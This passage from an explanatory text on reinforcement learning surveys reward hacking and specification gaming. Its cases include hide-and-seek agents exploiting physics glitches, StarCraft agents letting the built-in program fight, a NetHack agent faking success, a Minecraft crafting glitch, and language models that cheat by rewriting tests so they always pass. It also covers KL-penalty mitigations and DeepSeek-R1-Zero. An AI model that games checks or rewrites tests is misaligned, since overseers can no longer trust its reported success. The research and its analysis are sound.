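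Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of the six stages of growing complexity, but also list it among the unwanted ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment. The hiders' response of locking every box is just as hard to classify. It looks like sensible caution, but the hiders needed it only because of how the simulator handled force.

Other tricks were unwanted. In early versions of the game, the floor had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. The "wall" was probably a long box, since Baker and colleagues describe hiders shielding themselves with boxes as they fled. According to a summary on the technology site Packt Hub, hiders ran endlessly only "in rare cases", so it is unclear how common the behaviour was.

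Hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, the simulator let it pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Seekers found that they could launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Agents can also defeat a designer's plan without exploiting a physics error. In a variant of the game, the seekers earned reward by collecting food, and the hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. No rule prohibited this, though children playing the game would probably call it cheating. The trap protected the food, which is what the researchers had asked for. They were completely surprised by it but present it as an efficient, collaborative strategy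 rather than a fault.

### Why the reward treats them alike

Hiders earn 144 points if they stay out of sight for all 144 scored steps, whether they are inside a locked shelter, behind a box they are carrying across an endless floor, or in a shelter that the seekers can't enter because the ramps have gone through the wall. Training makes any of these strategies more likely if it earns more points than what the hiders were doing before.

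The same is true for the seekers. If they never get into a shelter, they earn −144. A seeker that surfs to the shelter in 60 steps and then keeps a hider in view for the other 84 earns −60 + 84 = 24 points. It would earn the same if it took 60 steps to get in with an ordinary ramp, as the designers had come to expect by then.

To tell an invention from a physics error, the agents would need to know which parts of the simulator its designers intended. A person brings that knowledge to the game as a prior, but the agents have only experienced the simulator. There, a box moves when an agent pushes it and also when an agent rides it, and nothing marks the second as a mistake.

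### What the researchers changed

To stop the hiders from fleeing, the researchers added walls around the play area and a penalty for leaving it, according to Dharna and colleagues. In the published version, an agent receives −10 if it goes too far outside a square 18 metres across. If the penalty applies on every step, a hidden hider outside the square gets 1 − 10 = −9 per step, which is worse than the −1 it would get for being seen inside.

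The penalty in the main game applied to agents but not to the objects they pushed out. In a simpler version with a single fixed room, agents also lost reward for taking an object outside. Baker and colleagues don't say whether the ramp trick prompted this rule, but it would make the trick much less rewarding.

The researchers left surfing in the game, and the hiders adapted by learning to lock the boxes. This defence was only partial, and the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Letting agents push themselves only while touching the ground would presumably have been a more reliable fix.

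Self-play missed KataGo's blind spot but exposed this flaw, because one side could use it to gain an advantage. Competition can therefore help designers find errors in an environment, but only those that the current players can use against each other.

### Did the agents learn general skills?

Baker and colleagues tested whether agents that built shelters had learned something they could use elsewhere. They trained these agents further on each of five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared the agents with networks that had no previous training and networks that had learned by exploration, earning reward for reaching situations they had rarely visited.

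| Test | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploring agent |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover | Slightly better than both |
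| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as the untrained network, but learned slightly more slowly |

The last result is the most surprising, because the agent had built shelters throughout most of its training, yet that experience gave it no advantage when it had to protect a cylinder instead of itself. Baker and colleagues conjecture that its skills were entangled, meaning that the network could not easily separate arranging boxes from the rest of playing hide-and-seek. The differences between the agents were small, and each test had only three to six training runs.

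The researchers also tested copies of the agent saved at each of the six stages. On the lock-and-return test, the copy from the last stage did 20% better than the copy from the first, so the agent's memory for places seems to have improved. On the two building tests, a copy that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as later copies. It was also much better than the later copies at counting hidden boxes, an ability the agent apparently lost as training went on.

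Without further training, the agents coped fairly well with four to six hiders or with extra ramps, and their reward declined only gradually. They had learned flexible ways to play hide-and-seek instead of just memorising particular games, but the tests give little evidence that they had learned to build in general.

### StarCraft agents that handed over the fighting

An environment can have flaws in the software around the game as well as in its simulated physics, as researchers discovered while developing the StarCraft benchmark in which agents let enemy shields grow back. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) describes small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side. StarCraft II's built-in program, which follows rules written by people, controls the enemy.

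Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without the extra rewards for damage. The agents' reward rose during training, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the units running out of what Foerster calls the simulator's "field of control". Once the units left it, the game's built-in program took over from the learning agents and did the fighting.

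The built-in program was therefore presumably playing both sides, and with equal armies it would win about half of its battles. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, as in the benchmark's option for rewarding only the result, the program would average about 0 per battle. Untrained agents that lose nearly every battle would average close to −1. To get most of the improvement from −1 to 0, the agents only had to learn to run away, which is much easier than learning to coordinate an attack.

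This reward depended only on winning, as AlphaGo Zero's did, so it had none of the loopholes of the damage reward. But the agents could win without doing the fighting themselves. The designers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. They could instead have penalised the agents whenever the program took over, which would have treated the same behaviour as a flaw in the reward.

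The published benchmark also prevents a milder form of outside help, a StarCraft II command that makes a unit move towards a distant enemy and attack it automatically. Samvelyan and colleagues let agents attack only enemies within shooting range, so the agents have to learn to approach enemies themselves.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

In a physical experiment, the environment includes everything in the room. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to build into chips, so Layzell wanted a design without one. He supplied ten transistors on a board of programmable switches that could connect them in many ways.

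An evolutionary algorithm searched for the connections. It tested a population of designs on the real board, scored each one, and combined high-scoring designs to produce the next generation. Unlike reinforcement learning, the algorithm had no policy to adjust after each action. It only needed a score to rank the circuits.

In preliminary trials, random circuits almost never oscillated, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. The rest of the score depended on how close the output came to the target frequency and how steady it was over 20 measurements spanning two milliseconds.

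Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope, which displays how a signal changes over time, showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The signals stayed steady just long enough for the scoring procedure.

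This kind of shortcut can arise whenever a search keeps whatever scores well. The radio circuits show that it doesn't require reinforcement learning or neural networks. They found one because Layzell had chosen a score that rewarded noise and the laboratory happened to contain a source of it.

Bird and Layzell treat the radio as a discovery because the search built a sensor that nobody had specified. They argue that a simulation could not practically do this, since a programmer has to decide in advance which signals can affect which parts. The surfing seekers suggest that a simulation can still surprise its programmers, who can write a rule without foreseeing everything it permits. But a simulated agent is confined to what its software can do, while a physical circuit, or an agent acting on real computer systems, can be affected by things its designers never listed.

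Even the genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although one worked again after the researchers reloaded its design onto the board. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. When the researchers simulated the circuits, including the stray electrical effects they expected in the hardware, none oscillated.

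## NetHack and Minecraft: agents given human knowledge still find shortcuts

The hide-and-seek agents and the search that produced the radio circuits started with no human sense of what counts as cheating. Two other research teams gave game-playing agents a great deal of human knowledge to help them explore, and agents in both projects still found shortcuts, so a lack of human priors does not explain every shortcut.

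### A language model's idea of progress

NetHack is a 1987 video game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. The computer generates a new dungeon for each game. One standard test for AI agents is to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agent earns 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing before that, so an agent that learns only by trial and error gets almost no feedback.

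Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model to supply the missing guidance. NetHack shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The researchers collected these messages from an earlier agent's games and turned them into a reward in three steps:

1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compared pairs of messages and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither.
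2. A small network learned to give each message a score r, so that the probability of preferring message a to message b is exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))). With a difference of 1 between the scores, the model prefers the higher-scoring message 73% of the time.
3. A new agent trained by reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of these scores and the game's own reward.

The researchers set the lower half of the scores to zero. They also divided each score by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game, so the agent received an eighth as much reward for a message's second appearance as for its first. The total reward from repeats of one message can't exceed about 1.2 times the first reward, so the agent can't keep accumulating reward in a loop as the boat did. Without this division, the agent endlessly sought out armour and weapons that its controls didn't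 let it use.

Llama's judgements made the agent play more like a person. NetHack players start with a pet that helps them fight, but killing it earns points. An agent trained only on the game's score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. An agent trained only on Llama's judgements did so in about a third of games and still scored higher.

### Finding the Oracle by hallucinating

Klissarov and colleagues report that the agent trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games on the Oracle task, while Dharna and colleagues report 40%. But when the researchers watched it play, it almost never left the first level.

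The agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating character in NetHack sees monsters as random other creatures. The agent then stayed near another monster without attacking it, even if it attacked first, until the game displayed that monster as the Oracle. The scoring software checked only which creature appeared to be next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

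Waiting worked because a neighbouring monster had another chance to appear as the Oracle each turn, as long as the agent didn't kill it. Suppose, for illustration, that the game picked the monster's appearance at random from 400 creatures each turn. The probability that a single monster would appear as the Oracle at least once in 200 turns would then be 1 − (399/400)^200, or about 39%.

A person would know that seeing the Oracle in a hallucination is not the same as finding it. Llama could describe NetHack's rules in detail and might have been able to make this distinction too, but it only compared messages and didn't judge whether the agent had succeeded. Human knowledge therefore influenced how the agent played but didn't correct the success check. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the check to exclude successes during hallucinations, the agent still found the real Oracle in some games,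 though less often.

Earlier agents had not discovered this trick. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers conjecture that Llama's guidance made the agent explore better, which exposed it to rarer parts of the game. An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't find the trick, which fits the conjecture, but it didn't find the real Oracle either. The guidance may also have taught part of the trick directly, since the messages that earned the most reward include several about killing monsters and two that offer the agent a corpse to eat.

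Llama's human knowledge of NetHack did not always lead to the trick. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded Llama's instructions while keeping nearly the same meaning, the new agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

In NetHack, the reward supplied the human knowledge. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) instead built it into the agent's starting behaviour. Bowen Baker, who had also led the hide-and-seek study, and his team at OpenAI used Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools for gathering better materials.

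The agent used a mouse and keyboard, choosing an action 20 times a second. Even a player already facing a tree must choose the attack action 60 times in a row to collect a log. An agent that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in 2^60, or 10^18, tries.

Online videos of Minecraft show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. The researchers therefore recorded about 2,000 hours of play by paid players, including their key presses and mouse movements, and trained a network to infer each action from the images before and after it. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second network on the labeled video to predict a player's next action from the images so far.

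This general model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The team then trained it further on videos of people starting new games. The resulting early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the general model but showed no new skills.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with rewards for each item needed along the way.

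| Starting point | Final reward | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | Almost none | Occasional sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| General model | About 13 | Items up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | 25 | Diamonds in almost 20% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Dharna and colleagues describe a shortcut that appeared when training started from the general model. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't crafted it. The player loses no materials and can't use the item. But the reward software counted the item as obtained, so the agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table without making one.

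Training from the early-game model did not produce this behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the model's stronger prior for gathering materials and making basic tools. An agent needs a real crafting table to earn rewards for better items, so one with a phantom table gets stuck.

With the game's actual rewards, this could reverse the advantage. A crafting table is worth 1 point, and the wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe and furnace that follow are worth up to 4 more in total. If an attempt to make a real table succeeds 30% of the time and the glitch always works, an agent that can't use the table averages 0.3 points from a real attempt and 1 from the glitch. An agent that can earn all 4 extra points averages 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points from a real attempt, which is more than the 1 point from the glitch.

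Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers blamed the glitch for the general model's failure to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe. That seems to conflict with the published run in the table, where the agent mined iron ore, which requires a real pickaxe. Baker and colleagues suggest that the general model got no further in that run because it was too unlikely to smelt iron for training to reinforce smelting. The glitch may have dominated a different run.

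### Two effects on the search

Human knowledge made these agents more likely to behave sensibly from the start, but it also made their search more effective, so they could find rare shortcuts. Text has the same two effects on a language model. A NetHack agent that dies early is unlikely to get the chance to eat a yellow mold and wait for the Oracle, and a Minecraft agent that presses keys at random will seldom use the recipe book.

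In NetHack, stronger search led the agent to a shortcut under the original instructions, but the agent behaved sensibly under the reworded ones. In Minecraft, the general model had enough skill to reach the glitch but apparently not enough to benefit from real crafting. The agent that started from the early-game model behaved sensibly.

These two cases can't show which effect is usually stronger. The shortcuts differed in value, since the hallucination earned the full reward while the phantom table kept the agent from earning later rewards. The Minecraft results also come from single training runs. Dharna and colleagues collected both cases because they were surprising, so they don't show how often human knowledge prevents a shortcut. A better test would vary the amount of knowledge while keeping the same shortcut available. Klissarov and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 and found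 that the larger ones produced more successful agents, but they used a different task and didn't count shortcuts.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting point

Designers can also limit how far training moves an agent from its human-derived starting point. They usually do this with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective for language models, which amounts to maximising:

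average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the current policy, π_ref is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the actions the current policy takes. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows when the agent often takes actions that were rare under the starting policy.

The policy that maximises this objective gives each behaviour a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), a standard result that Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use as their baseline. In the two-route example, the honest route averaged 0.6, the shortcut always earned 1, and the shortcut started 1,000 times less likely. The penalty then limits the shortcut as follows:

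| β | Final share of attempts that use the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% |
| 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.02 | Over 99.99% |

A β of 0.1 gives the same 5.2% as stopping the unpenalised training after 100 updates. In this simple model, a penalty has the same effect as training for less time.

The penalty restricts discoveries just as much. If the rare route were a brilliant Go move, a β of 0.1 would also hold it at 5.2%. If the move started a million times less likely than the familiar one, it would stay below 0.01%. A strong penalty therefore works best when people already know roughly what a good solution looks like.

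In Minecraft, though, a KL penalty helped the agent learn new things. Without it, progress stalled after about 100,000 games, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which the early-game model could already get. Baker and colleagues think that training erased skills such as making a pickaxe before the agent could earn any reward from them.

The researchers also wrote the penalty with the two policies in the opposite order, which penalises the agent heavily for dropping old behaviour but less than usual for adding new behaviour. If an action's probability rises from 0.1% to 50%, with one alternative, the usual penalty is 2.76 and the reversed one is 0.69. A high penalty weight still kept the agent from improving and a low one failed to protect its skills, so they started the weight at 0.2 and reduced it slightly after each round of training, reaching roughly 0.03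 after about 4,000 rounds.

### Experiments that vary the penalty

Recent experiments with language models have produced conflicting results on how well the KL penalty prevents reward hacking. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model trained on programming tasks without the penalty cheated in 49.8% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training. A stronger penalty reduced the cheating but also kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, which removed most of the benefit of training.

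*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar trade-off between exploration and safety. It points out that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction, and proposes holding back only the updates where the reward is unreliable.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found no such protection from the penalty. It trained a model to score well with a language model judge, using five penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight.

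*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that gradually weakening the penalty during training worked better than keeping it fixed. Periodically replacing the starting policy with the current one worked better still, possibly because this keeps the agent near good behaviour it has already found in training.

Li and colleagues' baseline suggests one reason the penalty may fail. If a correct answer and a cheat both earn 1, the factor exp(reward/β) is the same for both, so their relative probability never changes. If the agent in the two-route example could learn to give the correct answer directly, cheats would stay at 0.17% of all rewarded answers, whatever β is. An agent that often cheated at the start would also keep its initial proportion of cheats.

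Real training can depart from this baseline. Li and colleagues trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the rewarded answers, averaged over the problems. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, the share averaged 16% after training, but runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so these runs don't show a clear increase. At a higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average.

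The difference arises because one network handles all the problems. Rejecting a wrong answer on one problem makes the network less likely to give it on the others, and accepting it makes the network more likely to. A trick that works on almost every problem is therefore more likely to spread than one that works on only one. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

### Experiments that vary the starting knowledge

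Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues had three small models imitate 2,000 solutions to their arithmetic puzzle, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models shown more cheats generally began cheating sooner. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated in about 80% of its attempts at all three levels. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats, and at roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% were.

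In another of their experiments, a version of Qwen2.5-3B that had seen no examples cheated in about 60% of its attempts. The honest solutions in the 5% mixture may therefore have protected the model, much as early-game videos seem to have protected the Minecraft agent. However, the researchers did not design the two experiments to be compared this way.

The examples also affected which cheat a model used. A larger Qwen model that had imitated the mixed solutions cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The Qwen model that had seen no examples instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

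## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: learning to reason from answers alone

The researchers who built the NetHack and Minecraft agents added human knowledge because agents without it learned very little. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left some of it out when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers often have a language model imitate worked solutions before they train it by trial and error. DeepSeek skipped that step, gave the model questions, and had a program check its final answers.

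In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this choice because they suspect that human ways of reasoning limit what a model explores, and that unrestricted reinforcement learning is better at bringing out new abilities. They also think human solutions are not always good training material, because people often leave out the steps where they reflect on or check their work.

### Sixteen attempts at each question

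Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. A short instruction told it to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason. The researchers then repeated these steps 10,400 times:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program rewards each answer for being correct and for using the tags properly, with equal weight.
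3. The training algorithm scores each answer against its group of 16 and adjusts the network accordingly.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), uses the group score from the basic training loop. This score is an answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose only correctness counts and 2 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each correct answer scores 0.875 / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each wrong one scores −0.125 / 0.33, or about −0.38.

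| Correct answers out of 16 | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare mistake on an easy question counts as much as a rare success on a hard one. If no answer is correct, the model learns nothing about the problem. With DeepSeek's full reward, it could still learn to use the tags if only some of the answers used them.

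The score applies to the whole answer, so a false start in an answer that ends correctly gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. This suggests how backtracking could become more common without anyone asking for it. If answers that stop and go back are correct more often than others, training makes the whole pattern more likely, including the mistake that came before the correction.

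PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the final reward for an answer that is only partly written. That prediction is hard when the model may later contradict what it wrote first. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing each answer's reward with the group's average.

GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer, and a KL penalty discourages the model from drifting from a reference policy. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it started over the whole run. It wrote about 5.3 million answers, enough for a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per answer to turn up several times.

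### A fixed rule instead of a learned judge

A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check can compute. DeepSeek's program checked answers to mathematics problems by comparing the final answer with a known one, and answers to programming problems by running the model's code on test cases. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen language models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. A learned reward model is a neural network that estimates how good an answer is. It can also grade the reasoning, or tasks such as essays that have no single right answer. Retraining the reward model to counter the exploitation would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated training.

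Their supplement describes one such case from work on DeepSeek-R1, a later model meant for the public. To make R1 more helpful, the researchers trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. When they trained with this reward model, the reward rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell. They therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage.

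A fixed rule can also reward flawed work. It checks the answer but not the reasoning, so a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out earn the full reward. A faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. But the model can't raise its reward just by making an answer sound more convincing.

### Longer answers and more checking

The researchers tracked the model's progress on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when they took the model's most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem. Both final scores are well above the average for human contestants.

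| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| Hardest level of the MATH problem set | about 55% | about 90% |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions from many subjects | 64.4% | 68.9% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions about format | 58.6% | 46.6% |

The first MATH figure comes from near the start of training rather than from the base model. The last row shows that the improvement was narrow. DeepSeek did not reward the model for following instructions in general, and the model got worse at it.

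Test problems can leak into a model's training text. DeepSeek removed passages that matched them, but acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases. A contest held after training is a better check. R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, so at least for that model, memorised problems can't explain most of the result.

R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) to thousands, though no reward depended on length. Longer answers presumably became common because they were correct more often. But the researchers also doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, and both accuracy and length jumped.

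To measure checking and backtracking, Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". These became five to seven times as frequent during training. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, so this count may overstate how much the reasoning changed. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The two-route calculation predicts this pattern for a behaviour that is rare at first but is rewarded when it occurs, but the length limit also doubled at about the time of the spikes.

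The researchers highlight an answer from the middle of training as an "aha moment". The model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x and had squared both sides twice to get a fourth-degree equation. It then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," returned to the original equation and squared both sides again. The printed part of the new attempt repeats the earlier steps, so the excerpt shows the model going back over its work but not an insight.

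### Mixed languages, and the repair

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read. It sometimes switched within a single answer between English and Chinese, the two languages that mainly made up its base model's training text. A person writing out a solution normally sticks to a language the reader knows, but R1-Zero's reward did not depend on whether anyone could follow its reasoning.

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. To test its effect, the researchers trained a smaller model of seven billion parameters with and without the reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language and did about as well at mathematics but slightly worse at programming. Mixing languages therefore seems to have helped at most a little.

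DeepSeek also gave R1 some examples to imitate, which R1-Zero had not had. The researchers collected correct answers from R1-Zero, and people rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate several thousand of these examples before starting reinforcement learning.

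| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| Base model after imitating the rewritten examples | 59.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| Finished R1, after further imitation and reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

The first and third rows are the closest test of the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns hold a model back. The model that started from rewritten examples ended slightly lower on the mathematics contest, as the hypothesis predicts, but much higher on programming. It's not a clean test, because that model also had the language reward and a shorter length limit, and its examples originally came from R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to 59.0% to the small number of examples rather than to their human style.

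### What the base model already knew

R1-Zero was only partly free of human priors. It saw no human examples of reasoning during reinforcement learning, but its base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to Guo and colleagues, this text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and so a significant amount of worked reasoning. Some web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may also have learned indirectly from other AI systems.

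AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and could still learn, because one side wins every game. Random text almost never contains the right answer to a contest problem, let alone an argument for it. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model that already scored 15.6% on the AIME, an average of 2.5 correct answers in 16, so on problems of that difficulty training had correct answers to reinforce from the beginning.

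The quality of the base model mattered too. When DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to a 32-billion-parameter base model, it scored 47.0% on the AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% after learning to imitate R1's answers, without any reinforcement learning. So the smaller model learned much less from trial and error than from a stronger model's answers.

Guo and colleagues write that the model developed advanced strategies by itself. They also write that base models already have substantial potential, which good questions, a reliable check and enough computing power unlock. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and other researchers have since tried to find out which is more accurate.

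### Counting the problems a model can ever solve

The main test for this is pass@k. A model attempts a problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. The test measures how reliable the model is when k is 1, and gives an idea of which problems the model can solve at all when k is in the hundreds. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

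On a hypothetical test with two problems, A and B, training could make the model much better at A but almost eliminate its rare successes on B.

| | Chance of solving A per attempt | Chance of solving B per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0.05% | 40% | 56% |

Training made the model about seven times better on a single attempt but worse over 256 attempts, because the base model would probably have solved both problems in that many tries.

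*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, using tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, the model's average accuracy rose while the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

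The researchers also estimated how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base models could already produce it. For the hardest AIME problems, they drew 2,048 answers from a base model and found correct ones that were long and reflective, much like the behaviour DeepSeek had seen emerge in R1-Zero. On this view, reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but doesn't create them.

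One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by luck if it has enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On the AIME, it had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. The trained models did about as well, with 23 of 25 and four of six. The researchers report the same pattern for programming, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

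This evidence is strong for the models Yue and colleagues tested, but those in their main mathematics comparison had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than R1-Zero. They suggest that more training, better exploration and tasks in which a model acts over many turns might overcome the limit by producing abilities that the base model lacks. They also found that training a model to imitate a stronger one can expand the range of problems it can solve.

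### A few borrowed words

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) present some of the year's strongest evidence that training mainly redirects existing abilities. They trained a four-billion-parameter base model using GRPO, without first showing it any worked solutions. They then had the untrained base model answer 120 AIME problems and compared its preferred next token with the trained model's at each point. They used the trained model's choice where the two differed, at about 4% of tokens, and the base model's everywhere else.

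| Who chooses the tokens | Solved with 1 attempt | With 16 attempts | With 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with about 4% from the trained model | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the improvement in single attempts. The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so a typical answer contained around 250 borrowed tokens, and each one affected everything the base model wrote afterwards.

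The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Making the base model start with this word alone recovered 35% of the improvement. The word has no mathematical content, so presumably it helps because the text that follows such an opening tends to be someone working through a problem at length.

When Zhang and colleagues instead inserted "wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the start of words such as "recheck". The frequency of reflective words is therefore a poor measure of what such a model has learned. The benefit apparently comes from choosing the right word at the right moment, whether or not it sounds reflective.

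With 256 attempts, the trained model did no better than the base model, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work that found backtracking and checking in base models, and a study by Venhoff and colleagues that concluded that training mainly teaches a model when to use these habits.

However, in the last row of the table, the mixture solved more problems than the trained model, so the trained model's choices were more useful than its own results with many attempts suggest. Those results may have been lower because training had made its answers too similar. On average, 16 of its answers to a problem had only about three different openings, compared with almost 16 for the base model. The mixture also solved more problems than the base model, but that difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish whether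 reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning that the base model could not have produced.

### Training that reaches further

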